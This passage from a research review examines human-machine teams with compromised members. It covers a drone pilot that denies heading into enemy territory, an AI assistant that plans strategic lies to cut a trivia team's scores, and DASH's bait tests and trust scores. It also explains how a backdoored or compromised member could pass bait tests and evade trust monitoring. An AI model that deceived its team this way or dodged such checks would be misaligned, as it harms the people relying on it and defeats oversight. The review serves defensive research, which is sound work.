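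The framework is mathematical, and its tests measured computing time and plan length, so they don't show whether real observers would draw the predicted conclusions. They do suggest that hiding a goal takes longer. In a block-stacking puzzle, plans that hid the goal produced 9.3 observations on average, compared with 6.9 for plans that revealed it, because the actor had to include "time-wasting" steps. A crew that knows what a direct approach looks like might notice the extra steps.

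A loyal actor often has friends and enemies watching at the same time. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, extend the framework to this case with the example of a truck that has to deliver two packages. Factory A has two packages and factory B has two, so there are six possible pairs. The friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, and the hostile one can't. If the truck loads both of A's packages, the friend knows exactly which pair it is carrying, while the enemy still has to consider all six. The score for a plan is:

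score = (goals the enemy considers possible − goals the friend considers possible) ÷ (all possible goals − 1)

Here the score is (6 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 1, the best possible. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend is left with four pairs and the score falls to (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

If an attacker takes over the friendly observer, the enemy sees whatever the friend sees and can rule out the same goals, so every plan scores zero. Kulkarni and colleagues mention in a footnote that an actor can't balance the two aims if both observers have the same sensors. A team with a compromised insider is usually in this situation. Private codes and prearranged signals protect a team from outsiders, but the insider knows them too.

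The team can protect itself by telling each member only what its role requires. The pilot program needs the altitude limit for the next target, but it may not need to know which target matters most. Without that information, whoever hijacks the program will find it harder to choose when to cause a fault. But withholding it also makes a loyal program somewhat less helpful, because it could approach the most important target more carefully if it knew which one that was. The team can also change its plan once it suspects a member, which makes what the attacker has learned less useful. But if the team tells every member the new plan, the attacker will learn that one too.

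## What happened in experiments where a machine teammate worked against its team?

Near the end of the third Arizona State drone experiment, the researchers staged a hijacking in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it. Only 9 of 22 crews raised the alarm. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant helped student teams through ten rounds of a trivia game. Their scores fell when it then began to mislead them.

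Neither experiment measured how similar the team members' mental models were. The drone researchers recorded messages, photographs, trust and whether each crew dealt with each problem. The trivia researchers recorded how much influence members gave to one another and to the AI. Any conclusions about shared mental models are inferred from those measures.

### The pilot that denied its destination

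The navigator and the photographer in each drone crew believed their pilot was a computer program. In fact, a trained experimenter in another room played the part, a method called a Wizard of Oz study. The experimenter wrote in a restricted vocabulary like that of the software pilot in the second experiment, and the participants had templates for messages the pilot would understand. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions, four in one session and six in another a week or two later.

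*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 20 crews and 40 participants, while McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) report 22 crews and 44 participants in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. They left two crews out of one analysis because those crews performed well but overcame few failures, which may explain the difference.

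The experimenters caused three kinds of trouble and gave the crew a limited time to deal with each.

| Trouble | What went wrong | What the crew had to do | How often crews overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The pilot's or the photographer's screen lost information, such as the distance to the target | Get the information from each other and take a good photograph within 400 seconds | 65% |
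| Pilot failure | The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed | Keep sending the pilot the correct information | 64% |
| Hijacking | The pilot flew towards a forbidden enemy area and denied that it was going there | Report it by chat to "intelligence", a role the experimenter played | 41% |

Each crew faced the hijacking only once, so the 41% is 9 of 22 crews. With so few crews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to a little over 60%, and the top of that range is close to the figures for the other failures.

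The crews also had help that victims of a real attack would not get. During training, the experimenters pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigator and told her to alert intelligence if the aircraft headed for it. 41% looks low given that she only had to notice where the aircraft was going and report it, without working out that somebody had taken over the pilot.

But the training took place in the first session, at least a week before the attack, and the crew had flown about six and a half hours of missions by then. A navigator who had forgotten the waypoint would have failed in the same way as one who remembered it but believed the pilot's denial or was too busy to look at the course. Forgetting is a gap in the task model, believing the denial is misplaced trust in a teammate, and not looking is a lapse of situation awareness. The researchers could have distinguished forgetting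 from the other two by asking every navigator afterwards which waypoint was off limits.

The earlier pilot failures may have made the hijacking harder to recognise. By the last mission, the crews had seen the pilot misunderstand messages several times and had learned to resend the right information, which is a sensible response to a program with poor comprehension. A navigator who saw the aircraft turn the wrong way could easily have assumed it was another misunderstanding and sent the waypoint again, which would not have stopped a hijacked pilot. This is a guess about what the crews were thinking, but it shows how an accurate model of a machine's ordinary faults could delay the right response to an attack.

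### Was it the attack or the timing?

Every crew faced the hijacking in the last ten minutes of Mission 10, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of its timing. By then, the participants had been working for most of a long day. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams*, the last mission was also harder, with 20 targets instead of the 11 to 13 in earlier missions. A crew might have missed any unfamiliar problem at that point.

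Tiredness alone doesn't explain the rest of the results very well. Over the ten missions, crews overcame more and more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures, while their overall performance and their efficiency at targets rose. If they were just wearing out, we would expect them to get worse at handling both kinds of failure. Their difficulty seems to have been more specific to problems with the pilot, although a trend over ten missions is weak evidence about the last ten minutes of the last one.

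The three rates are also hard to compare because the experimenters set the time limit for each failure according to how difficult they thought it was. The gap between 41% for the hijacking and 65% for the display failures might have been smaller with a longer limit for the hijacking or a shorter one for the display failures. A better design would put the hijacking in different missions for different crews, and give some crews a display failure in the final ten minutes instead.

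Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, left the hijacking out of their analysis because it happened only once. They used message times to estimate how long each crew took to design a new way of working after a failure, and how long to carry it out. By this measure, crews coped better with display failures than with pilot failures, even though McNeese and colleagues found that crews overcame the two about equally often. Both results can hold because a crew can take longer over one kind of problem and still finish within the time limit.

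Demir and colleagues suggest three reasons. A blank display is more obvious than a pilot behaving oddly. People took longer to identify what was wrong with the pilot. They may also have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue. All three reasons would apply more strongly to a hijacked pilot that denied anything was wrong, but this is an extrapolation, since Demir and colleagues didn't analyse that event.

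The trust questionnaires complicate the third reason. On a five-point scale, participants' average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after Mission 4 to 3.54 after Mission 10. They were also more likely to wish for a good way to keep an eye on the pilot (4.18) than on their human teammate (3.30). These participants do not sound complacent, but the photographer may not have had time to watch the pilot while operating the camera.

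The second questionnaire also came after the hijacking, so the lower figure may partly be a reaction to it. McNeese and colleagues suggest that participants formed a poor opinion of the pilot in the first session and carried it into the second. A questionnaire just before Mission 10 would have measured how much the crews trusted the pilot when the attack began, which matters most for explaining why they missed the attack.

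### What the better crews did

Over the ten missions, crews sent more information without being asked and requested less, which fits an improving team model. The hijacking came when the crews were most practised, and most of them still missed it. Because no crew faced a hijacking early on, it is unclear whether or how practice affected their ability to notice it.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* compares two crews from Mission 10, only one of which was efficient at its targets. Every member of the efficient crew sent messages more often during each failure, and the crew overcame all the failures, including the hijacking. The other crew communicated more during the display failure and overcame it. During the pilot failure, its navigator sent no messages, and during the hijacking, its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or hadn't noticed the problem.

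Crews may have talked more because they had already noticed the aircraft heading for enemy territory and had something urgent to write about. The result therefore doesn't establish that talking more when something seems wrong helps crews catch a hijacking. A more informative test would be whether crews that talked more *before* the hijacking were more likely to catch it.

The efficient crew's messages were also less regular, with a determinism score of 48% compared with 54% for the other crew. The paper nevertheless describes the efficient crew's communication as "more rigid". This looks like a slip, because elsewhere the paper links success to flexibility, as does *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018). The 2018 paper also compares one high-performing and one low-performing crew. It uses entropy, a measure of how varied a system's behaviour is,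 and finds that the better crew was more flexible both in its messages and in the activity of the whole system. A six-point difference in determinism between two crews is very weak evidence on which to base advice about how to communicate.

McNeese and colleagues also sorted 20 of the crews into low, medium and high performers. Questionnaires from the whole experiment suggest that the navigator and photographer trusted each other less in low-performing crews. They were less willing to admit their mistakes to each other (3.50 on the five-point scale, against 4.33 in high-performing crews) and more likely to wish for a way to keep an eye on each other (4.00 against 2.50).

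Trust between people could matter in a hijacking. If the aircraft turns the wrong way, the navigator may first think that she typed the wrong waypoint. If she says so, she and the photographer can check the message log and soon see that the mistake wasn't hers. Otherwise, neither of them will suspect the pilot until later. But McNeese and colleagues sorted the crews by their scores and by all the failures they overcame, so these figures don't show that trust between people helped anyone catch the hijacking. Low trust might also result from doing badly.

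### An assistant that began to lie

The attack in *Learning to Lie* lasted much longer. Musaffar and colleagues recruited 75 university students, who played in person in teams of three. In each of 25 rounds, a team chose the difficulty of a question, and each member answered it alone. The team then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided influence among themselves and the AI. Finally, they saw the correct answer and their score.

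The score is the total influence that the team gave to members who were right. If *a*ij is the share of influence that person *i* gives to member *j*, and *p*j is 1 if member *j* is right and 0 if not, then:

score = sum of *a*ij × *p*j over the three people and all four members

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara each divide one point of influence as follows.

| | To Ana | To Ben | To Cara | To the AI |
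|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Ana | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| From Ben | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| From Cara | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If only Ana and the AI are right, the team scores 2.5 out of 3, with 1.1 for the influence it gave Ana and 1.4 for the influence it gave the AI. If the AI lies and only Ana is right, the team scores 1.1.

To do well, the team needs to know whom to believe on each question. Each row of the table records whom one person expects to be right, which comes closer to a team model than anything in the drone experiment. Researchers could compare the rows with each other to measure similarity, and with the members' records to measure accuracy. The game rewards only accuracy, so if all three people gave the AI 0.9, they would agree very closely but lose 2.7 of their 3 points whenever it lied.

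In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it combined a model of how people allot influence with a planning method from reinforcement learning to decide when a lie would do the most damage. When it lied, it backed the person who had been the most accurate so far, provided that person was wrong in that round. To the others, it would have looked as if a reliable teammate and the AI had independently reached the same answer. If everyone was right, the AI told the truth.

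### How much harm the lies did

The attacker came in two versions, which used different models of people. Twelve teams faced a version that adapted Guo and Yang's model of trust, and 13 faced one that used a neural network trained on how people had allocated influence in the game. Average scores fell under both, but in the 2025 preprint the drop was statistically significant only for the neural network (p < 0.01). For the trust model, p was 0.12, meaning a drop at least that large would occur about 12% of the time if the attack had no effect.

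Musaffar and colleagues still conclude in the 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, that both attackers can effectively harm a team. The preprint's p-value supports a weaker conclusion about the trust-model attacker. That attack may well have worked, but 12 teams were too few to show it.

Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's last 15 rounds with its own first ten, but they also had no control group that played all 25 rounds with a helpful AI. Teams might have scored less in the later rounds because they were tired or bored. However, the neural-network attacker did significantly more damage than the other attacker (p < 0.05). Both groups had played the same number of rounds, so tiredness would not explain that difference unless one group happened to tire faster.

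The experiment shows that a hostile AI can hurt a team, but not how much of the harm came from the AI's choice of lies. An AI that broke down after round 10 and gave more wrong answers at random would also have lowered the scores. A third group working with such an AI, one that made as many errors as the attacker, would have let the researchers measure how much more harm the attacker did by modelling its teammates' trust.

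### Distrusting the AI without crediting Ana

As the neural-network attacker kept misleading them, the teams learned to give less and less influence to the answers it chose (p < 0.001 for the trend). But they didn't learn to give more influence to their best member's answers or less to their worst member's. Those trends were weak, and under the trust-model attacker they were slightly reversed.

In the example, this would be a serious mistake. Suppose Ana is right, the AI is lying, and everybody decides to stop trusting it. If all three move the AI's share to Ana, the score rises from 1.1 to 2.5, the same as if the AI had told the truth. If each of them keeps the AI's share, it rises only to 1.5. Identifying the bad teammate therefore recovers less than a third of the loss. To recover the rest, the team has to work out who deserves the influence instead.

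Musaffar and colleagues give several possible reasons. People may be slow to judge other people, or the three students on a team may have been too similar in ability to tell apart. The AI's way of lying may also have damaged the best member's reputation, because every lie drew attention to a question that this person had got wrong. If so, the attack would have worsened the team's model of its human members as well as of the AI, and removing the AI wouldn't have repaired it.

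This is hard to settle because Musaffar and colleagues measured the influence given to each member's answer, rather than to the member directly. When the AI chose the same wrong answer as its best teammate, a fall in support for one was also a fall in support for the other. The researchers could have avoided this overlap by asking people after each round how good they thought each teammate was.

People may also have judged the AI more quickly than they judged one another. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that participants started with a high opinion of the AI, perhaps from using systems such as ChatGPT, and that a mistake on an easy question then made them trust it much less. If so, the teams detected that the AI had become unreliable but may never have suspected that it was hostile. This made no difference to the score, because a team should give less influence to an adviser in either case.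 But a drone crew would have to respond differently to an unreliable teammate than to a hostile one.

The team's task was easier in the game than it would be in most workplaces, because everyone saw the right answer within minutes. Musaffar and colleagues expect that people could do worse without quick feedback. However, their attacker also needed the feedback, since it based its lies on everyone's record of right and wrong answers. They think this dependence makes the attack largely ineffective outside the laboratory. That seems plausible for this program, but a human attacker could often judge without a formal record whether a team still trusted its assistant.

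### Language models in the same position

Musaffar and colleagues also asked four language models to divide the influence among team members in place of the students. The models saw the members' answers, their past records and the team's chat from the original games, but not the questions, whose answers they might have known from training.

DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the students over the 25 rounds, and GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. All four did significantly worse during the attack. Performance fell most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason step by step before answering. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that these models compound an early error by reasoning from it, but also note that they did better before the attack and so had more room to decline.

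These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would do. The researchers also replayed games that had already happened, so the AI's lies were a response to the students' records, and the language models could not change what anybody said in the discussion. A model that could have asked Ben why he disagreed with Ana might have done better. Newer models tested this way would have the same limits.

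GPT-4o mini allotted influence better when it could read the chat, while a longer record of who had been right made little difference. The chat evidently contained clues about who knew the answer that the record did not. This result is worth pursuing with newer models. A follow-up, *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), used recordings of the same 25 teams. It found that the best language models could tell helpful stretches of play from adversarial ones about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

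### Attacks that make people abandon a good machine

An attacker may want people to stop listening to a machine that works. If the drone crew no longer relies on the pilot program, the crew loses photographs even after an engineer has removed the intruder. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of attack with 225 online participants in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*. Each participant worked alone with an AI, so the experiment concerns advice more than teamwork.

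Participants identified birds in photographs, choosing from nine categories such as sparrow and gull. For each photograph, they made a guess, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The AI was normally right 96% of the time, but the researchers made it fail on five of the first 16 photographs by slightly distorting the images. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others they chose birds that people tend to feel sure about. They estimated which birds these were from the answers of an earlier group of 179 people, counting a bird as easy if most of the group gave the same answer.

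The last ten pictures had no distortions, and the AI got every one right, so any disagreement with it was a mistake. Participants who had seen it fail on easy birds disagreed with it more often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust in it, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.07).

The effect was small, however. The choice of pictures to attack explained about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. A person who knows birds will also agree with an accurate AI without relying on it, so Lu and colleagues looked separately at pictures on which a participant's first guess differed from the AI's answer, and counted how often the participant switched. This better measure of reliance showed no significant difference between the groups. Every group also faced some kind of attack, so the experiment can't show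 how much trust people lost compared with having no attack.

It made no clear difference whether the AI gave a random wrong answer or the one that its own measurements rated least similar to the bird, even though an absurd mistake might seem harder to forgive than a confusion between two similar birds. Lu and colleagues suspect that the AI and the participants had different ideas of which birds look alike, so the "least likely" answer may not have seemed especially absurd to a person.

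The finding about easy pictures fits Musaffar and colleagues' suggestion that the trivia AI lost trust when it missed easy questions. People can catch a machine's mistakes most easily when they already know the answer, so those mistakes shape their opinion of it. An attacker who wants to discredit the pilot program would make it fail in ways the crew would notice at once, for example by having it fly past a large, clear target. To keep the crew believing the program, the attacker would instead leave such targets alone and corrupt a figure that only the program can check.

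## Can tests built into a shared mental model find a compromised member?

A team can check on a member by giving it a bait task, which looks ordinary to the member but has a right answer that only the tester knows in advance. For example, the drone crew's commander could add a fake target with an altitude limit of 2,000 feet to the mission, then measure the aircraft's altitude from the ground. If the aircraft flies past at 2,600 feet, something is wrong with the pilot program, the altimeter or the messages between them.

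Bait tasks have a forerunner in volunteer computing, where a project sends pieces of a large calculation to strangers' computers and some of the strangers return false results. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* compares two remedies. The project can send every piece to several volunteers and take a vote among their results, but this at least doubles the work and works poorly when there are many saboteurs. It can also "spot-check" the volunteers with extra jobs, which adds only a fraction to the original time. Sarmenta, a computer scientist at MIT, developed and studied these methods in simulations, along with a way of estimating each volunteer's credibility.

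*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds bait tasks into the shared mental model of a human-machine team. DASH stands for "Deception-Augmented Shared mental model for Human-machine teaming". It was tested only in a computer simulation, in which the human analyst was also simulated.

### A mission under DASH

The simulated team has several unmanned ground vehicles with cameras, an AI classifier that identifies what is in their pictures, an analyst and a command centre. The team must find a set number of objects of one kind, such as ten people, within a time limit. The command centre gives each vehicle an area to search. When a vehicle sees a possible target, it sends a picture to the classifier, and neighbouring vehicles may come to photograph the object from other angles.

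The classifier divides its belief among five types of object and keeps the remainder as uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above 0.25, it asks the analyst how likely each type is. The final score for each type is:

score = classifier's belief + analyst's estimate × classifier's uncertainty

Suppose the classifier gives a car 0.3 and a truck 0.1, with an uncertainty of 0.6. The analyst gives the car 0.1 and the truck 0.9. The car then scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the truck scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the analyst has changed the answer from car to truck. If the classifier had given the car 0.5 and the truck 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, the same estimates from the analyst would have left the car ahead by 0.53 to 0.47. A compromised analyst therefore has the most influence over the hardest pictures, where a wrong answer also looks most like an honest mistake.

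Each member keeps an individual mental model. The task part contains information such as maps and detected objects, and the team part contains roles, positions and a trust score for each teammate. The command centre regularly merges these models into a shared one, which it uses to assign work. The classifier also uses the trust scores to decide whose pictures to look at first.

Trust scores also limit what a suspected member can learn about the team's plans. The probability that a member receives a piece of information equals its trust score, so a vehicle with a score of 0.6 gets about 60% of what its teammates would otherwise send.

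The method depends entirely on the command centre, which holds the merged model, the trust scores and the answers to the bait tasks. Wan and colleagues assume that no attacker can tamper with it because it runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's processor. An attacker who did get in could declare any member loyal or compromised.

### From disagreement to recovery

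The command centre updates trust by comparing the classifier's answer about a picture with the analyst's. Every team member that handled the picture, including the vehicle that took it, gains trust if the answers match and loses trust if they differ. When several vehicles photograph the same object, a vehicle that contradicts the others also loses trust.

A good vehicle can therefore lose trust when the analyst misjudges its picture. To deal with this, the command centre in DASH gives a member a bait task when its score falls below 0.3, before deciding whether to take it out of service.

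| Member | Bait task | What happens after a failure | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Photograph an object that the command centre has planted | Reinstall its software | 2 missions |
| Classifier | Judge a simulated false detection, which the analyst also checks | Inspect its code and retrain it | 3 missions |
| Analyst | Classify a picture whose contents the centre already knows | Bring in a replacement | 5 missions |

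Spare vehicles, spare classifiers and standby analysts take over in the meantime. A member that passes its bait task goes back to work with its trust score reset to 1.

### How long a bad member can last

Wan and colleagues calculate a member's trust from its record of matching the rest of the team:

trust = (matching tasks + 10) ÷ (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001*t*)

Here *t* is the time elapsed. The two tens have the same effect as crediting each newcomer with ten matching tasks, so trust starts at 1. The last factor slowly lowers everyone's trust, by about 10% after 100 time steps.

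Suppose a member does one task per time step and never matches the rest of the team. After 22 tasks, its trust is 10 ÷ 32 × 0.978, or about 0.306. After 23, it is 10 ÷ 33 × 0.977, or about 0.296, which is low enough for the command centre to issue a bait task. The same calculation gives the delay before a bait task for other kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | When trust first falls below 0.3 |
|---|---|
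| Never matches | Task 23 |
| Matches on 50 tasks, then never again | After 111 mismatches |
| Matches half the time | About task 530 |
| Matches nine times out of ten | About task 1,100 |
| Always matches | Task 1,204 |

A member with 50 good results can thus give 111 bad ones in a row before anyone tests it. A good record gave the same kind of protection in Guo and Yang's model of trust, but the protection is stronger here because a newcomer starts with ten successes and no failures already counted.

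The formula is also barely affected by occasional sabotage. A compromised member that spoils one task in ten reaches the threshold only about 100 tasks before a member that has made no mistakes, and mostly because time has passed. A loyal member that makes honest mistakes at the same rate reaches it at exactly the same point.

These delays were calculated from the printed formula, and the simulated team may have reacted faster. Under the supplement's update procedure, passing a bait task clears a member's record, so a member that turned bad straight afterwards would trigger another test after only 23 mismatches. Wan and colleagues also say in one place that vehicles start with moderate trust, such as 0.5, although the formula gives 1. A lower starting score would shorten the first delay.

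*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses a different rule for computer network users, whose trust scores change only after the system has determined whether an alert was genuine. A genuine alert lowers the score and a false alarm raises it, within limits of 0.10 and 0.95. Users don't lose trust merely for being involved in a disagreement, and they are never fully trusted, whereas DASH restores a member to 1 after a single pass. But an insider might deliberately set off harmless false alarms to raise their score. The rule also needs a reliable way to settle each alert, which a drone crew in flight may not have.

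### What the simulations found

Wan and colleagues compared four versions of the team, each in 100 simulations of 200 missions. Attacks succeeded most often against vehicles, less often against classifiers and least often against analysts. The table shows the results for the setting in which members were most vulnerable, where 60% of attacks on vehicles, 40% on classifiers and 20% on analysts succeeded. "Defence" here means taking members with low trust out of service.

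| Version | Successful missions | Chance that the classifier is compromised | Chance that the analyst is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH: shared model, defence and bait tasks | Over 80% | About 10% | Under 2% |
| Shared model and defence | About 60% | About 55% | About 30% |
| Defence only | About 20% | About 80% | About 65% |
| Neither | About 10% | About 95% | About 90% |

The largest improvement, about 40 percentage points, comes from adding the shared model to a team that already has a defence. Bait tasks add roughly another 20. But in the version without a shared model, the classifier also can't ask the analyst for help and the vehicles can't share what they see, so the 40 points measure the combined benefit of the shared model and this other cooperation. The researchers also didn't simulate a team with bait tasks but no shared model, so the results can't show whether bait tasks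 work better as part of a shared model.

Even under DASH, about 65% of vehicles were compromised, compared with nearly all of them in the other versions. Missions still succeeded more than 80% of the time, which suggests that keeping the classifier and the analyst uncompromised matters much more in this simulation than protecting the vehicles.

The large benefit of bait tasks is harder to explain. DASH leaves far fewer compromised members in place than the version without bait tasks, although Wan and colleagues' description implies that it should leave at least as many. They describe the version without bait tasks as removing a member as soon as its trust falls below 0.3, whereas DASH first waits for a bait task, which can only delay or prevent the removal. One possible reason for the result is that DASH also tests members whose trust is still high, since Wan and colleagues write elsewhere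 that analysts receive known pictures "periodically". Another is that the version without bait tasks uses up its spare members replacing loyal ones. Running DASH with only periodic tests, and then with only tests triggered by low trust, would help separate these explanations.

Wan and colleagues also give three different success rates for DASH under heavy attack. The abstract gives about 80% at "high attack rates", eight times the baseline. For the highest attack rate, the discussion of the results gives about 70% and the conclusion gives about 60%, which can't both be right. The 80% probably comes from the test in the table, where DASH did about eight times as well as the team with neither protection, but the attack rate in that test was only 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three figures are far above the baseline, which fell below 10%, but they differ too much to quote any one of them as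 DASH's success rate under heavy attack.

The shared model itself was scored on quality, the share of exchanged information that is correct, and coverage, the share of all exchangeable information that members actually exchange. At the highest vulnerability, DASH scored about 0.75 for quality and 0.9 for coverage, while the version without bait tasks scored about 0.6 and 0.7. The two versions without a shared model scored zero on both because they exchanged nothing. For quality, this means dividing zero by zero. The zeros follow from how the scores are defined and don't measure how well those teams understood the situation.

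Neither score measures what the analyst believes, so a team could have a perfect score while its analyst ignored every message. The simulation had no human participants, so its results don't reflect boredom, offence, suspicion of the tests or slowness to learn how the classifier behaves. The attackers also did not change tactics in response to the defences. Wan and colleagues plan to add adaptive attackers and to try the system with real vehicles and operators.

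### What a failed test is worth

Suppose that 1% of members are compromised, that a compromised member fails a bait task half the time, and that a loyal one fails 5% of the time through honest error. Out of 10,000 members, 100 are compromised and 50 of those fail. But 495 of the 9,900 loyal members also fail, so only 50 of the 545 failures, or 9%, come from compromised members. If the command centre replaced everyone who failed once, it would remove about ten loyal members for every compromised one.

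Repeating the test helps a great deal if one failure doesn't make the same member more likely to fail again. About 25 compromised and 25 loyal members would fail twice, so a member who fails twice has a 50% chance of being compromised. A third failure raises that chance to 91%.

The answer depends heavily on how often honest people make mistakes, and airports have similar data. Many use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to some X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats, so they missed 12%. Using 12% instead of 5% changes the calculation considerably.

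| Failed tests in a row | Probability of compromise if loyal members fail 5% of tests | If loyal members fail 12% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 4% |
| Two | 50% | 15% |
| Three | 91% | 42% |

With a 12% error rate, someone who fails three tests in a row is still probably loyal. Airports sensibly treat low scores as a sign of poor performance. Under European rules, a screener whose overall detection rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before going back to work.

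A loyal analyst may also fail two tests for the same reason. Suppose that the 5% of loyal analysts who fail the first bait task can't recognise a particular kind of truck, and the second task shows the same kind. All 495 of them fail again, but only 25 of the compromised members do. An analyst who fails both tests then has about a 5% probability of being compromised, which is lower than the 9% after one failure. A second test is much more informative if it differs from the first and the analyst takes it on another day.

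Axelsson (1999) made the same point about software that looks for intruders in computer systems. When intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the software's usefulness, and he calculated that it might have to be as low as one in 100,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies that wait before responding.

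DASH partly solves this problem by testing members that are already under suspicion. If, for example, 30% of the members whose trust has fallen below 0.3 are compromised, a single failed test raises the probability that a member is compromised to 81%, even though the test is no better than before. This advantage weakens if many loyal members also reach the threshold, either because their scores slowly decay or because their teammates' mistakes count against them.

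Passing the test is also informative, but DASH gives it too much weight. If the suspect with a 30% chance of being compromised passes, the probability falls only to 18%. DASH resets trust in the member to 1, so the team temporarily trusts a recent suspect more than a loyal member with a long record of good work. A smaller increase in trust, followed by another test, would fit the evidence better.

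### Passing the test and staying compromised

So far the compromised member has failed half its bait tasks, but a careful attacker would aim for a much lower failure rate. Wan and colleagues describe attacks that plant a "backdoor" in the classifier, so that it misidentifies certain pictures and behaves normally on everything else. If the backdoor affects one picture in 100 and the command centre picks its bait pictures at random, the classifier will pass 50 tests in a row about 60% of the time, and each pass clears its record. The supplement's list of simulation settings omits how often a compromised member fails a bait task, although the results must depend on that rate.

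A hijacked pilot program waiting for one important target will also fly correctly past any bait that looks routine. To catch it, the commander would have to make some fake targets look as important as the real one, which means inventing orders, maps and a reason for the mission. This is harder than slipping a known picture into an analyst's queue, but it would catch an attacker that a routine test would miss.

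Realistic bait is hard to make, even for pictures. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. In some images, the fake object seemed to pass through a real one or float at an odd angle. In others, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, as when a gun was on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images when the computer had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

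Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because about two-thirds of the images look real. That is reasonable for training honest screeners, but a compromised analyst could answer correctly on the obvious fakes and lie only about other pictures. If she would fail half of all tests when she can't spot any of them, spotting a third lowers her failure rate from 50% to 33%. She still risks failing a test whenever she lies about a picture that looks real, so the obvious fakes weaken the test but don't make it worthless. Using only bags in the tests would make the flaws rarer, but a compromised analyst who worked this out could lie only about trays.

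Bait tasks may also help loyal analysts do their jobs. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra known targets would keep them alert. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and only 10% of the real displays contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback, and they showed no sign of raising more false alarms.

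In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained that letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets guide people's attention towards similar-looking objects. If a team always used pictures of trucks as bait, its analysts might therefore get better at finding trucks but no better at noticing people, and the bait could train them to look for the wrong thing. A later experiment suggests that the improvement comes from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback alone, so secret bait might have some of the same benefit.

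Watching ordinary work is an alternative to inventing fake tasks. *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats* (2025) models a member's hidden intention as an unknown number and tries to estimate it from the member's actions. In its example, a person helps a robot to carry something but secretly lets the robot do most of the lifting, and the robot could estimate how much effort the person is trying to save. This method avoids recognisable bait, but it has to distinguish holding back from tiredness, and it cannot detect an insider who is still behaving normally. Musaffar and colleagues suggest using language models to flag suspicious behaviour in records of a team's work, so that people can decide where to look more closely.

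### What testing does to loyal members

Wan and colleagues estimate that DASH cost 20–30% more to run than the other versions, and about 50% more when members were at their most vulnerable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the team values success. To illustrate, they compare two ways of checking pictures. The classifier alone succeeds 67% of the time at a cost of 0.3, while the analyst always succeeds at a cost of 3. They weight success at 0.7 and cost at 0.3, subtract the weighted cost from the weighted success, and find the classifier is the better choice. The analyst becomes the better choice once the weight on success exceeds about 0.89, and a rescue team might well give success more weight than that.

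Testing can also harm loyal people who fail. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council warned that screening employees for rare security threats could stall or end the careers of many loyal and valuable people. The National Academies' news release on the report, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), advised the US government not to rely on lie detectors for this purpose, although they perform well above chance in investigations of specific events. A bait task may be a better test because it measures performance directly instead of trying to detect lying from bodily reactions, but it still has to find a few compromised people among many loyal ones.

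Replacing an honest analyst also damages the team's mental models. Her replacement may know the task well but not where this classifier goes wrong, and the players of the Marvin game lost real money while they learned that. The simulation counts the five missions the analyst is out of service, but its analysts are interchangeable, so it leaves out this damage. An attacker could even use the tests to remove a good analyst by tampering with the bait picture sent to her or the answer she sends back.

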